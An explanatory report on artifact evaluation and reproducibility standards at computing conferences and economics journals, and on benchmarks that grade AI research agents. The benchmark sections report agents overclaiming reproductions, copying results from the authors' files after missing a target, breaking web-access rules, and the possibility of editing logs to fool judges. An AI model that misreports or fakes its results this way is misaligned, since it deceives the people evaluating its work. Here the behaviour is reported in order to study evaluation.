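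Some research can be evaluated only on the authors' own machines. The main contribution of Enzian, a project at ETH Zurich, is a custom-built computer, so ASPLOS had to adjust its procedure to let evaluators use one remotely. But many authors offer their own machines for more ordinary reasons. The 2022 chairs recommended allowing this only when no academic cloud has the necessary hardware. Two such clouds, Chameleon and CloudLab, let evaluators run experiments on many machines for free. D'Elia and colleagues also propose publishing a list of the hardware that evaluators have, so that authors can design a smaller experiment to fit it. Pirelli gives the example of imitating a cluster on one computer by adding artificial network delays.

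The wording of the badges leaves room for weak artifacts too. ACM's "functional" badge calls for a complete artifact, yet EuroSys and many other conferences accept a minimal working example. The "reproduced" badge requires the "main results" but doesn't define them. If the evaluators find that the storage system is 1.4 times as fast as its rival instead of twice as fast, one might award the badge because the system is still faster, while another might refuse. De Viti, Pirelli and Anand, in *Artifact evaluation, theory and practice*, mention artifacts with the "available" badge that held only compiled programs, and one that was empty.

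EuroSys responded in 2022 with checklists that turn each definition into concrete criteria, and the evaluators liked them. Some still felt a yes-or-no badge was too crude, since readers may assume every claim was fully confirmed. D'Elia and colleagues also propose a permanent steering committee to maintain the guides and keep records, because chairs currently serve for one edition and pass on little of what they learned.

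*Rethinking Artifact Evaluation for Software Engineering in the Age of Generative AI* warns, however, that AI tools make it easy to produce artifacts that look polished and well documented but contain little evidence. An agent could satisfy every checklist item about documentation and folder structure without having run a sound experiment.

An artifact can also get worse after it passes evaluation. In several cases at EuroSys, authors accidentally deleted important scripts or data while tidying up the final version, and careful evaluators noticed. When D'Elia and colleagues checked in March 2025, only two of the 161 artifacts with an "available" badge had disappeared, one of them at its uploader's request. They suggest that authors should need the chairs' permission to delete an artifact, and that a paper should lose its badges if its authors delete the artifact without permission.

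### Should evaluators reproduce results at all?

Some evaluators think the emphasis on reproduction is a mistake. *The goals of artifact evaluation*, an essay by a researcher who has served on artifact evaluation committees since 2021, argues that it crowds out code that other people can read and build on, which would be more useful. Authors who put their limited effort into a detailed appendix and scripts that regenerate every figure have less left for cleaning up the code. Evaluators follow the appendix and look at little else. The essay describes artifacts that passed every check even though their code was "a nightmare" and largely undocumented.

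Its author also doubts that reproduction does much to increase trust. In the time available, evaluators are unlikely to find a bug that invalidates the results, and even less likely to catch an author who faked them. CHES, a conference on cryptographic hardware, dropped its "reproduced" badge in 2025. It now asks authors to imagine a graduate student in 2030 whose supervisor wants the artifact changed to do something new.

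There is some evidence that artifacts with the badge can be hard to use. Mirkovic, Liang and Balenson (2026), in *Measuring Ease of Reuse for Security Research Artifacts with Results-Reproduced Badges*, tried 97 artifacts from two security conferences, all of which had passed a reproduction check, and got 43 running within an hour. Ballon, in *Even Verified Cybersecurity Research Artifacts Can Be Hard to Reuse*, adds that only 23 took less than ten minutes of active effort. Three artifacts had stopped working four months after their evaluation. The badge therefore doesn't guarantee reusable code, but the study had no comparison group of artifacts without the badge, so it can't show whether the reproduction check made artifacts easier or harder to use.

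One reply, from Pirelli's post on the SIGOPS blog, is that the two goals support each other. An artifact that strangers have already installed and run is easier for the next person to use as a baseline or to train a new student.

De Viti and colleagues propose separating reusability from reproduction. The committee would award a single badge for reusability, using precise checklists for each type of artifact. Reproduction would move to "reliability tracks", where researchers publish short papers that confirm or contradict earlier work. These researchers would have more time than an evaluation committee and would get a publication. They would also have to replicate the result without the original artifact.

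The proposal suits human researchers better than agents. It delays the check until somebody finds a claim interesting enough to investigate, and most agent-written papers might never attract that interest. It also fits a community that trusts its members. Most participants at HotOS saw too little evidence of fraud in computer science to justify thorough checks on every paper, and the report includes a comment that committees have no reason to "be the police". That trust is harder to extend to research agents, because the Carnegie Mellon researchers found defects in most of the AI-generated papers they examined.

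Readable code still matters for an artifact standard, because a person must be able to check whether the code labeled "method A" implements method A. The objection centers on competition for the authors' time, which largely disappears when an agent can tidy its code and write the reproduction scripts in the same afternoon, though evaluators' time remains scarce.

D'Elia and colleagues favor eventually making artifact evaluation mandatory, with exceptions for industry papers and some others. USENIX Security has already done this in part. They would first require academic authors to make their artifacts available, and later to make them functional. After five years of running the process, they consider reproducibility too elusive to require of every paper.

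## USENIX Security and the American Economic Association: making artifacts compulsory

Voluntary evaluation misses papers whose authors don't take part, so some publishers have made artifacts compulsory. USENIX Security, a leading computer security conference, has required authors to share their artifacts since 2025 but lets them decide whether anyone runs the code. At the American Economic Association (AEA), which publishes several of the most prestigious economics journals, staff check the data and code behind accepted papers before publication and run the code when they can.

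### The USENIX rule

USENIX split artifact evaluation into two phases in its 2025 call for artifacts. The first is compulsory and covers only availability. After a paper is accepted, its authors place the artifact in a permanent archive such as Zenodo, and committee members check that it is there before the final version of the paper is due. A GitHub page or personal website doesn't count. The second phase is optional and begins after the final papers are in. Authors can then apply for the "functional" and "reproduced" badges, and they have about four weeks to work with the evaluators to fix problems.

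Only the first phase carries a penalty. Under USENIX's *Ethics and open science policy*, a paper faces immediate rejection, even after conditional acceptance, if its authors don't share their artifacts by the deadline. A paper that fails the second phase is still published, but without the extra badges.

USENIX accepts licensing restrictions, nondisclosure agreements and ethical concerns as reasons to withhold artifacts. An ethical concern might be about releasing attack code for a flaw that nobody has fixed yet. If researchers train a malware detector on files that an antivirus company doesn't allow them to publish, they can cite the license as a reason to withhold the files, but they still have to share the detector's code and anything else the license doesn't cover.

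Since 2026, authors who want an exception to artifact sharing have had to justify it when they submit the paper, and the reviewers decide whether to accept the justification. If the reviewers reject it, the authors must share the artifact or the paper won't be published. For sensitive files, USENIX recommends a restricted deposit, which keeps a permanent copy in the archive while the authors control who can open it. A paper loses its acceptance if its authors restrict files that aren't sensitive.

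*Why Johnny Adopts Identity-Based Software Signing* (2025), an interview study about a tool for signing software, is an example of a partial exception. The researchers share their interview questions and their codebook, which lists the categories they used to sort the answers. They withhold even anonymized transcripts because many of the interviewees hold senior positions and the group was small enough for readers to guess who they were. The paper has the 2026 "available" badge, so a paper can have the badge even if nobody else can see its underlying data.

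### Artifacts at submission

In 2025, authors could wait until after acceptance to release anything. For 2026, USENIX's *Announcement and Call for Papers* requires an anonymized artifact with the submission, along with an appendix listing everything needed to evaluate the paper's contribution. Reviewers use the artifact in their assessment. After acceptance, authors in the first 2026 cycle had one week to deposit a permanent copy, down from five weeks a year earlier.

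The change makes it harder to comply with the rule while releasing very little. In 2025, the committee checked that authors had released everything they promised in the paper, so they could release less by promising less. In 2026, USENIX also told the committee to compare the archived files with those the reviewers had seen and to check that nothing supporting the main contributions was missing.

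It also partly solves a problem at EuroSys, where the people who decide on a paper never see its artifact. A USENIX reviewer who suspects that the malware detector doesn't work as described can open the code before voting on the paper. But the call doesn't specify whether reviewers should run the code or how much of it they should read.

Some papers, such as purely mathematical ones, may have no artifact to share. USENIX's *Submission instructions* mention a box that authors can tick to declare that artifact evaluation does not apply to their submission. These submissions skip the availability check, so the reviewers have to notice if authors ticked the box wrongly.

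### Many more artifacts, but fewer checks on each

*ReproDB* describes a database of artifact evaluation results from 13 security and systems conferences. The database's page on *USENIX Security* lists badge counts by year. The percentages in the table are shares of the artifacts with an "available" badge, and the 2026 row covers only the first of that year's two cycles.

| Year | Available | Functional | Reproduced |
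|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 107 | 98 (92%) | 65 (61%) |
| 2023 | 138 | 119 (86%) | 96 (70%) |
| 2024 | 142 | 126 (89%) | 99 (70%) |
| 2025 | 394 | 204 (52%) | 150 (38%) |
| 2026, first cycle | 149 | 51 (34%) | 44 (30%) |

The number of available artifacts nearly tripled in the first year of the rule. The number with reproduced results grew by about half, even though that check remained optional. Some authors may have chosen to go on to the second phase because they already had to prepare an artifact. The counts leave out papers with no artifact, so they don't show how many authors received a full exemption.

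At the rates seen in the first 2026 cycle, a year with 394 available artifacts would yield about 116 reproduced results, compared with 150 in 2025. The reason for the drop is unclear, because the optional phase worked in much the same way in both years.

NDSS, another leading security conference, is a rough comparison. secartifacts, a site that publishes evaluation results for security conferences, lists 114 evaluated artifacts for NDSS 2026, of which 97 were functional and 70 had their results reproduced. The NDSS Symposium says it accepted 265 papers that year, so 26% of all its papers had reproduced results. The rate for the first 2026 cycle of USENIX Security was 30%, and it would be lower if it included papers with no artifact. Sharing artifacts is far more common at USENIX Security, but the two conferences have similar rates of reproduced results, which matter most to an artifact standard.

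Researchers also disagree about how much sharing has increased. ReproDB's *Systems vs. Security* calls open-science mandates the most effective way to raise participation and credits the USENIX policy with more than doubling it in a year. Vansteenhuyse, Bols and colleagues (2026) searched nearly 9,000 papers from the four leading security conferences for links to code and data. Their paper, *Not All Those Who Share Are Lost*, reports that sharing had risen steadily since 2000 but that recent policy changes did not consistently bring further increases. The changes did coincide with a clear shift toward stable hosting.

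The two findings are compatible because the first study counts participation in artifact evaluation and the second counts papers with shared code. An author who put code on GitHub in 2024 and skipped artifact evaluation appears only in the second. If the same author deposits code on Zenodo in 2025 to comply with the rule, participation rises but the number of papers with shared code stays the same. Part of the jump from 142 to 394 may therefore come from authors who were already sharing. The rule was still useful for them, since the studies of older papers often found dead links.

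USENIX's rule allows authors to comply with minimal artifacts. According to the USENIX *Badges* page, the compulsory badge requires neither working code nor documentation.

In 2025, 190 of the 394 available artifacts did not earn the "functional" badge. Some authors never applied for it, some applied and failed, and others had nothing to run, as in an interview study. The counts don't separate these groups, so we can't tell how many of the 190 artifacts lacked substance. At most, the counts show that almost half of the artifacts passed the compulsory check without anyone confirming that they worked.

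### How the AEA checks a paper

The AEA appointed Lars Vilhuber of Cornell University as its first data editor in 2018, and his replication lab began checking papers in September 2019. The lab handles about 400 articles a year, according to the AEA Data Editor. Its checks cover every article with a statistical analysis or a simulation.

After a journal conditionally accepts a paper, the authors upload a replication package, the economists' term for an artifact. A member of Vilhuber's team, usually an undergraduate, first examines the package without running anything, checking whether the authors have cited their data, explained where it came from, and included all the code. The findings go into a preliminary report.

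The Labor Dynamics Institute's *AEA Jira workflow*, the lab's manual, then tells students to check whether they have the software and hardware to run the code, or could get them in a reasonable time. If so, a student sets up the environment, runs the programs, and compares the output with the paper. According to the manual, this "almost always involves some debugging". If the code needs too much debugging, the lab sends the package back.

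The check covers the programs that prepare the data as well as those that produce the published tables and figures. If a paper's result depends on how its authors dropped incomplete survey responses, a package that starts from the cleaned data will regenerate every table without showing that step. The AEA's *Data and Code Availability Policy* therefore requires all the programs that turn raw data into analysis data, even when the authors can't provide the raw data itself.

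Authors receive a written report and submit a corrected package, which the lab checks again. The AEA Data Editor's *What to expect next* explains that this repeats until the package is acceptable. The paper becomes "forthcoming" and goes to copy editing only after that. Each failed round delays publication, so authors have a strong reason to fix problems quickly. USENIX Security authors have no such reason to make their code work, because their paper is already final when the optional phase begins.

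By late 2025, the lab had written 4,470 reports on 2,791 manuscripts, an average of 1.6 per manuscript, and most papers needed no more than two rounds. The average could be somewhat higher, since Vilhuber (2025) gave totals of 4,440 reports and 2,389 manuscripts, or 1.9 per manuscript, in an April 2025 talk, *Best Practices for Reproducible Science*. The lab can't have handled 400 more manuscripts with only 30 more reports, so it probably changed how it counts.

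The defects are often mundane. A sample report from the AEA Data Editor, with identifying details removed, describes instructions that are clear but sparse. They omit the fact that the data for three appendix tables is missing, and neither they nor the paper includes directions for getting the main dataset. Some variables have names like "e1" and "m1" but no labels. An author could fix most of these problems in an afternoon, but without that fix, another researcher might never work out what "e1" means.

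The AEA's process is closer to an artifact standard than anything at EuroSys or USENIX Security. A package that fails blocks the paper, but authors can revise it and try again. The process is more lenient than such a standard because students try to debug the code before they give up on it. The lab also accepts some packages that it had no means of running, so a published AEA paper has passed a check of its data and code, but nobody may have reproduced its results.

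The AEA also gives short papers from its annual meeting a more limited check than peer-reviewed articles, according to *Papers and Proceedings Deposit Evaluation*, Vilhuber's checklist for those papers.

### Data that the checkers may not see

Much of economics relies on tax records, medical files and company data that researchers may use but not share. USENIX Security would treat these as grounds for an exception. Vilhuber's talk lists the AEA's exceptions as "None", which is possible because the policy requires authors to document the data precisely and explain how others can get access, but has never required all data to be public. Access can't be exclusive to the authors.

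A study of how a tax credit affects employment might use individual tax returns that the authors can't upload. They can upload the code that processes the returns and describe how another economist would apply to the tax agency for access. Someone who obtained the data could then run the code. If the authors had a private arrangement that the agency would never offer to anyone else, the study would not meet the policy.

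Vilhuber acknowledges a gray zone for authors who don't own their data. They can't guarantee that the owner will preserve it or keep granting access, and some contracts forbid them even to name the company or place the data came from. They may redact parts of their code for this reason, but they still have to describe the processing in full.

One way to run the code before publication is to ask a third party who already has access to the data. About a dozen times a year, or for roughly 3% of the articles the lab handles, a third party runs the code under the AEA's protocol and reports the outcome. Each arrangement depends on that person's cooperation.

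Vilhuber also describes a way to rely less on a trusted person. The computing platform that runs the analysis would package the output with a record of the execution and digitally sign both. Readers could then confirm which program produced the output without seeing the data, as long as they trust the platform.

Both arrangements would suit research agents that work with confidential data. A hospital could let an agent write its analysis code using artificial patient records, then have its own staff run the code on the real ones. A signed record would also help with experiments too expensive to repeat, by showing that the runs behind a claim took place.

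### Do papers reproduce when sharing is compulsory?

The best evidence comes from economics and political science. *Reproducibility and Robustness of Economics and Political Science Research* (Brodeur and colleagues, 2026) examined 110 recent articles from leading journals that all require authors to share data and code. Independent researchers reproduced the published results for 85% of the studies, starting from the processed data where authors had not provided the raw data. Some attempts failed because code or data was missing or because the code did not run.

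That is far better than the 14 in 100 for packages from ICSE, but the comparison is uneven in the journals' favor. An economics package is usually a set of scripts for common statistical software, while a software engineering package may be a complete system with dozens of libraries.

Brodeur's project also found coding errors in about a quarter of the studies, not counting minor problems such as missing packages and broken file paths. Compulsory sharing had not prevented these errors, but it had allowed outsiders to find them. The teams' reports also covered whether the results held up under other reasonable analyses. About half of the teams spent 5 to 20 days on a report, and most of the rest took longer.

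*Scaling Reproducibility* used an AI-assisted workflow to retrieve and run the packages behind 384 studies published between 2010 and 2025 in political science's three top journals. A study counted as reproduced only if the whole paper could be reproduced. The rate was 29.6% for papers from before the journals tightened their rules with a joint transparency policy and 79.8% for those after it.

Most of the failures came from missing packages. The workflow found an accessible package for 251 studies and fully reproduced 237 of them (94.4%). This implies that about 133 studies had no accessible package and only 14 had one that did not fully reproduce. In this field, getting authors to deposit their files solves most of the problem. That is encouraging for the USENIX approach, although security software is harder to run than a regression script.

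The before-and-after comparison can't isolate the effect of verification, because the journals combined it with compulsory archiving, and later papers also had newer code and authors who were more used to sharing. If verification alone made packages run, many of the older packages that are still accessible should fail, but there were only 14 failures in the whole sample. Verification may have helped mainly by ensuring that the deposited packages were complete.

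### Checking ten times as many papers

Neither organization could handle a sudden, large increase in papers without much more labor. Research agents could plausibly cause a tenfold increase. At its reported pace, the FARS system alone would produce about 3,800 papers a year, nearly ten times as many as Vilhuber's lab handles.

The compulsory check at USENIX Security, which confirms that an artifact's files are in the archive and match the paper, should be quick. If two committee members each spent half an hour on every artifact, checking the 394 artifacts of 2025 took about 390 hours. Ten times as many would take 3,900 hours, about what two full-time employees work in a year.

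The optional phase takes much more reviewing time. In 2025, at least 204 artifacts went through it with at least two reviews each, or at least 408 reviews in total. At eight hours per review, the rough figure for EuroSys, they took about 3,300 hours. USENIX's 2025 call for committee members expected each evaluator to assess around two artifacts per cycle, or four a year, so the reviews needed at least 102 people. With ten times as many papers, the phase would need more than 1,000 evaluators, or almost 2,000 if every available artifact had to go through it.

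The AEA pays its checkers, which makes its system easier to cost. Since 2019, 201 undergraduates have worked in the lab, each contributing to an average of about 22 reports. Every student gets about 20 hours of training. The lab's summary doesn't give the hours per report, so the estimate below uses the 6.5 hours that the ICSE testers spent on each package.

On that basis, an article with 1.6 reports takes a little over 10 hours, plus about an hour and a half for its share of the training. At an assumed wage of $20 an hour, this costs about $240. If each report took 15 hours, the cost would be about $510. Neither figure includes computing time or the salaries of the students' supervisors.

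| Check | Hours per year now | Hours with ten times as many papers | Full-time staff needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| USENIX Security, availability only | 390 | 3,900 | 2 |
| USENIX Security, optional phase | 3,300 | 33,000 | 18 |
| AEA, documents and code | 4,700 | 47,000 | 26 |

The last column assumes 1,800 working hours a year. All these figures are rough, but confirming that files exist takes minutes and running them takes most of a day, so the gap between the first row and the others would remain even if the assumptions were far off.

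Finding the people would also be hard. At its current output per student, Vilhuber's lab would have to recruit around 290 new students a year instead of about 30. In *Practical Training in Reproducible Methods for Undergraduates*, Vilhuber, Sachdev and Nizard suggest that university classes could check packages as coursework, drawing on a shared pool where authors place their packages before submitting to a journal. They estimate that a class could respond within two to three months, and they find that students learn many of the necessary skills within about five articles. But packages vary in difficulty, and someone would have to choose suitable ones and review the students' reports.

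Software could take over some of the work. In *Supporting Artifact Evaluation with LLMs* (2026), a language-model toolkit set up 28% of the runnable security artifacts by itself.

Money may be short even at the present scale. The AEA Data Editor expects cuts to the lab's budget in the coming years, and Cornell already contributes the computing time and tuition waivers. For agent-written papers, the obvious party to charge is whoever runs the agent. The AI Scientist could write a paper for roughly $15, so a human check at $240 would cost 16 times as much. An operator with one important result might pay that, but one who submits thousands of papers hoping a few get through probably would not.

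## PaperBench and RECLAIM: agents graded on what their code regenerates

Checking takes far fewer human hours if a program runs the code and a language model grades the output. OpenAI built an early test of this kind, *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025), in April 2025. AI agents had to rebuild the experiments in 20 papers from ICML 2024 without looking at the original authors' code. A search of the agents' logs for forbidden web pages found ten violations in 646 runs, and those submissions scored zero.

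### One script on a fresh machine

Each agent normally had up to 12 hours on a machine with one graphics processor. It received the paper and clarifications from the paper's authors, but not the grading criteria. It had to submit a repository with a script, `reproduce.sh`, that runs all the experiments. The graders copied the repository to a clean virtual machine and ran the script.

Running an agent's code on a fresh machine reveals if it works only where the agent wrote it. EuroSys evaluators can miss this problem when they run an artifact on its authors' cluster.

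The fresh run also lets the grader exclude old results. An agent may leave a table of results in its repository, either from an earlier run or made up, and the grader can ignore any results file older than the fresh run.

This doesn't stop every copied result. If a script reads "3.0" from an old file and writes it to a new one, the new file looks fresh. The PaperBench grader checks results against the script, its log and the new files, but not the rest of the source code, so it could miss a copy made there. Starace and colleagues acknowledge they can't rule out loopholes. They also report that the agents' scripts ran for an average of 5.5 minutes, which suggests that few repeated the full experiments.

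### Credit for code that never ran

The OpenAI team wrote the grading criteria for each paper together with one of its authors, which took several weeks per paper. The criteria form a tree. At the ends of the branches are yes-or-no questions worth 1 or 0, and every other point in the tree gets the weighted average of the points below it. The score at the top is the submission's score. The questions come in three kinds:

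- Code development: does the repository appear to contain a correct implementation of some part of the paper?
- Execution: did running the script carry out a particular step?
- Result match: does the output of the fresh run agree with a particular result in the paper?

Only 566 (7%) of the 8,316 questions for the 20 papers are about matching results, though their weights can make them count for more than 7%.

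Suppose a paper claims that method A beats method B by 3 points, and that the gap grows with more training data. An invented tree for this paper could look like this, with the main comparison worth three times as much as the second experiment:

| Branch | Question | Kind | Weight | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main comparison (weight 3) | Is there code for method A? | Code | 2 | 1 |
| | Is there code for method B? | Code | 1 | 1 |
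| | Did the script train both? | Execution | 1 | 1 |
| | Did A win by about 3 points? | Result | 1 | 0 |
| More data (weight 1) | Is there code for the larger datasets? | Code | 2 | 1 |
| | Did the script train on them? | Execution | 1 | 0 |
| | Did the gap grow? | Result | 1 | 0 |

The first branch scores 4/5 = 0.8 and the second 2/4 = 0.5. The whole submission gets (3 × 0.8 + 1 × 0.5) / 4 = 72.5%, even though it matched no results. If the script had crashed on its first line, the branches would score 0.6 and 0.5, and the submission would still get 57.5%.

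Partial credit is useful for tracking how agents improve, because almost every early attempt would score zero without it. Under an artifact standard, which has a different purpose, neither of the paper's two claims would count, whether the submission scored 57.5% or 72.5%.

### How accurate the judge is

Grading one submission can take a human expert tens of hours, so PaperBench uses a language model, OpenAI's o3-mini, as the judge. The judge receives the paper and the most relevant files, and grades one written criterion at a time.

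To measure the judge's accuracy, PaperBench compared its grades with those people gave to attempts to replicate five papers. The judge scored 0.83 on F1, which penalizes both wrong passes and missed ones. A perfect score is 1, and random guessing scored 0.49. The judge cost about $66 per submission, compared with $1,200 for an expert working 12 hours at $100 an hour.

The judge was most accurate on result matches, with an F1 of 0.94, compared with 0.82 on execution and 0.72 on code. A language model judges the output of a run more reliably than the correctness of unexecuted code, which is a further reason to run the code.

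Splitting the grading into small questions also seems to affect the score. In a test on one submission, the judge scored it 93% when grading the whole tree as a single question, but 25% when answering all 361 questions separately.

### PaperBench scores in 2025 and 2026

In the main 2025 test, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 21.0%, OpenAI's o1 scored 13.2%, and four other models scored less than 10%. Most of the models often stopped early, either treating the work as finished or hitting a problem they couldn't solve. With a version of the agent that could not stop early, o1's score rose to 24.4%, but Claude's fell to 16.1%.

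The team also recruited eight people who had or were working toward PhDs in machine learning. On three papers, the best of three human attempts averaged 41.4% after 48 hours of work, against 26.6% for o1. Splitting the scores by kind of question shows where the credit came from:

| Average score (%) | Code | Execution | Results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 20 papers | 35.4 | 1.8 | 0.7 |
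| o1 with 36 hours, 20 papers | 42.4 | 7.4 | 1.4 |
| Best human attempts, three papers | 72.4 | 20.4 | 8.9 |

Even the people earned less than a tenth of the credit available for results, so their score of 41% doesn't mean they reproduced 41% of the findings. Starace and colleagues would not expect the original authors' code to get a perfect score, because such code is often incomplete or has bugs.

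In August 2026, Alibaba's model developer, Qwen, reported much higher scores: 93.0 for its Qwen3.8-Max, 90.5 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 88.8 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. According to a note under the table, these scores come from Code-Dev, a cheaper version of PaperBench that skips the fresh run and grades only the code questions. They should therefore be compared with o1's 43.4% on Code-Dev in 2025, although a different judge graded o1.

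Agents have become much better at writing the code a paper calls for, but the new scores don't show whether that code runs or regenerates any results. In the invented example, the submission that crashed on its first line would get 100% on Code-Dev. Across o1's attempts in 2025, Code-Dev scores and full scores were only weakly correlated, at 0.48.

### RECLAIM: one result per paper

*RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, September 2026) is a newer benchmark that grades agents on a single result from each of 100 NeurIPS 2025 papers. For each paper, it fixes in advance the least resource-intensive experiment that still supports the central claim, along with the number that experiment should produce. For a paper on adapting image-recognition models, for instance, the target is 79.42% accuracy on a set of satellite images.

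The agent has the target number but must work out the settings that produce it. For 62 papers, its result must fall within the authors' stated tolerance, or within 5% of the published value if they state none. For most of the others, the result must beat a baseline or reach a threshold.

The papers fall into three groups according to what their authors released:

- Run (34 papers): the code, the data and the trained model are all available.
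- Retrain (33 papers): the trained model is missing, so the agent has to train it.
- Reimplement (33 papers): the code is missing, so the agent has to write it. This is replication in ACM's sense, while the other two groups are closer to reproduction.

The researchers checked by hand that the released files were accessible. Each agent could then use an H100, a powerful graphics processor, for up to 96 hours.

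An LLM judge, Claude Sonnet 5, reads the logs and saved outputs, traces the reported number to the command that produced it, and gives a score from 0 to 10. A score of 8 or more counts as a reproduction. If the agent copied or invented the number, the score is 0.

RECLAIM requires each agent to name one command that regenerates its number from a clean state, but unlike PaperBench, it never reruns the experiment to check the result. The agents could also edit the log files, and the benchmark has no check for this. An artifact standard would need both RECLAIM's precise targets and PaperBench's rerun on a fresh machine.

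### How often the agents succeeded

Four agents each tried every paper once, and the judge confirmed 73 reproductions in 400 attempts (18%).

| Agent | Run | Retrain | Reimplement | All papers | Cost per attempt | Cost per reproduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 41% | 27% | 12% | 27% | $13.66 | $50 |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 26% | 27% | 15% | 23% | $18.56 | $80 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 15% | 18% | 6% | 13% | $10.45 | $80 |
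| MiniMax-M2.7 | 9% | 15% | 6% | 10% | $6.17 | $61 |

Graphics processors account for 78% of the costs, and the models account for the rest. The three groups are the same size by design, but papers without code are less common at NeurIPS than in this sample. Weighting the groups by their share of NeurIPS papers would raise DeepSeek's overall rate from 27% to about 30%.

Human graders also scored every attempt that started, and the judge's F1 score against their grades was 0.82. If the judge's errors were split evenly between false passes and false failures, about 13 of the 73 confirmed reproductions would be wrong.

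These rates also understate what the best agents can do, because the researchers left out Claude, GPT and Gemini to save money. On CORE-Bench, an older test in which agents rerun released code that is known to work, recent models have scored near the maximum. RECLAIM is harder partly because nobody confirmed beforehand that the released code works.

The agents' own reports were unreliable. They claimed 128 reproductions, but the judge confirmed 73. MiniMax claimed 43 and had 10 confirmed, while DeepSeek claimed only 19 and had 27 confirmed. A rule that relied on the agents' written conclusions would have accepted many failures and rejected some successes.

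### Why most attempts failed

A language model sorted the attempts by their main outcome. The largest groups of failures were:

- In 76 attempts, the agent ran the right experiment but got a number outside the tolerance.
- In 63, it wrote its own version of the method without checking any part of it against the paper.
- In 46, it ran a different experiment from the one behind the claim.
- In 38, it used the wrong model, dataset or scale.
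- In 31, the run ended before it produced a number.

Another 24 attempts got stuck on installing or building software, and 13 never started an experiment. In nine attempts, the agent ran the experiment, missed the target, and instead reported a number from a file in the authors' repository. A judge that only compared the final number with the paper would have passed these copied results.

Checking the intermediate numbers would have exposed many of the problems in the second group. In one attempt, MiniMax built its own version of a paper's baseline, the simpler method the paper sets out to improve on. The paper reports 61.4% for the baseline, but MiniMax's version reached 54.21%. The agent added the paper's new method on top anyway and ended at 40.82%, below the target of 65.9%.

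More computing time would probably not have helped much. The failed attempts used an average of 29% of their budgets. For the papers with the largest budget, agents used only 6.2% of the available hours and succeeded once in 48 attempts.

Of the 73 successful attempts, 58 started from the paper's main script, compared with 160 of the 299 failed ones. This fits the demand for one documented command in an artifact standard, but it doesn't prove that a main script causes success, since papers that have one may be easier in other ways.

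### Judging claims instead of repositories

PaperBench measures how much of a paper an agent has rebuilt, while RECLAIM tests whether one claim holds up. The difference shows in a much larger test at ICML 2026, a 19-day event at which 1,221 people used coding agents to examine 2,226 accepted papers (Abid, *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML*). The agents extracted 35,908 claims, about 16 per paper. Hugging Face's *Reproducing ICML 2026*, the organizer's guide for agents, calls for a separate page on each major claim, with its setup, runs and results.

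An automated judge found at least one verified claim in 51% of the papers, but only 266 papers (12%) reproduced in full. Someone could report either figure as the share of papers that "reproduced". A verdict on each claim avoids this ambiguity, because readers can look up the claim they depend on.

Someone still has to define the claim well, and matching a single number can be too weak a test. One RECLAIM paper introduces LayerNorm Scaling, a change to the internal structure of language models. The paper reports that this change lowers perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, from 26.73 to 25.76, and the agents' target was 25.76.

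DeepSeek's agent got 24.93, which is within 5% of the target, and the judge counted the result as reproduced. But the agent's model reached 25.07 without the new method, so the improvement had shrunk from 0.97 to 0.14. The judge noted the smaller gap and attributed it to using a single seed.

The 25.07 is also within 5% of the target, so a model without the new method would have matched the number too. The paper claims an improvement, so a better target would have been the difference between the two models, with a tolerance well below 0.97.

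### What a failed attempt shows

A reproduction can fail because of the agent, the computer it used, the released files or the paper. RECLAIM provides plenty of evidence of failures caused by the agent. DeepSeek reproduced 27 results and MiniMax only 10, so MiniMax failed on at least 17 papers where DeepSeek succeeded, and those failures are weak evidence of problems with the papers.

Some failures come from the machine the agent runs on. MiniMax had eight installation failures on papers with everything released, and five of those failures involved libraries with no prebuilt version for the cluster's processor type. DeepSeek ran into the same missing versions and once got past the problem by building a library from source.

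The hardest cases to interpret are the 76 attempts that ran the right experiment but didn't match the paper's result. Salunkhe and colleagues didn't have anyone repeat these experiments by hand, so they can't tell whether the cause was an agent's mistake, the hardware, an unlucky random seed, or an error in the paper.

In other cases, the released code is faulty but the claim is correct. The evaluation script for TabDPT, a model for tabular data, crashed on five datasets with more than ten categories. After DeepSeek's agent fixed the bug, all four main results came within 0.002 of the published values. An evaluator not allowed to repair code would have rejected this artifact.

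A less obvious bug affected TAMI, a method for predicting links in networks that change over time. Its training script accepted a setting of 0.9 but never passed it on, so the program used 0.5 without any error message. Muse Spark's agent noticed, corrected the script and got an average of 98.90 over five seeds, against 98.89 in the paper. If an evaluator had run the released script and missed the target, they would have been running a different experiment from the one the paper described.

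Agents sometimes find real errors in papers. At the ICML event, agents contradicted or disputed at least one claim in 23% of the examined papers. The confirmed problems include a flawed theorem about robustness, a training objective that differed between the paper and its code, and an evaluation distorted by the filler symbols that pad short texts to equal length. Some authors have started making corrections.

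But reviewers later disproved some of the refutations, and for 242 papers, separate teams reached conflicting results. Abid concludes that people still need to oversee such work, partly to catch flawed assumptions. The confirmed problems are convincing because, unlike a failure to reproduce a number, they identify a specific fault that others can check.

Without such a fault, a RECLAIM agent's failure is weak evidence against a paper. Even the best agent failed on 20 of the 34 papers with everything released (59%). The earlier calculation assumed a failure rate close to this for true claims, and a failed run there was barely evidence against a claim.

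A success is more informative if the judge can trace the number to a real run. Even then, the success is weaker evidence than it looks if the agent knows the target in advance, as in RECLAIM, or may have seen the paper's original code during training.

Failures should be easier to interpret when a research agent has packaged its own experiment well. But a new finding has no published number to compare with, so the evaluator can check only whether the agent's files support what it reports.

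## Into the Unknown: 135 agent papers checked against their own files

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Into the Unknown*, built a benchmark for new findings. They collected research problems with no published solution, had nine AI agents write a paper on each, and graded every paper against the code and logs that came with it.

### Fifteen open problems

Ten scientists, nearly all current or former staff of US national laboratories, contributed the problems. Each problem extends a published or recent paper by one of them, in fields such as quantum computing, plasma physics and materials science, and needs only computer experiments. Some require a better method, such as one that reconstructs a function from fewer measurements. About half are more exploratory. In one, the agent has to find out how much hardware noise a quantum algorithm can tolerate before its answer becomes useless, which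 means working out which experiments would settle the question.

The scientists also set the conditions for success. An AI system drafted the instructions and grading questions, and the scientists made 112 edits. One draft required improvement on the "vast majority" of five test functions. The final version requires a large improvement on at least four, where "large" means matching the older methods' final accuracy with no more than half the measurements. The instructions include every graded condition, so agents don't have to guess the criteria.

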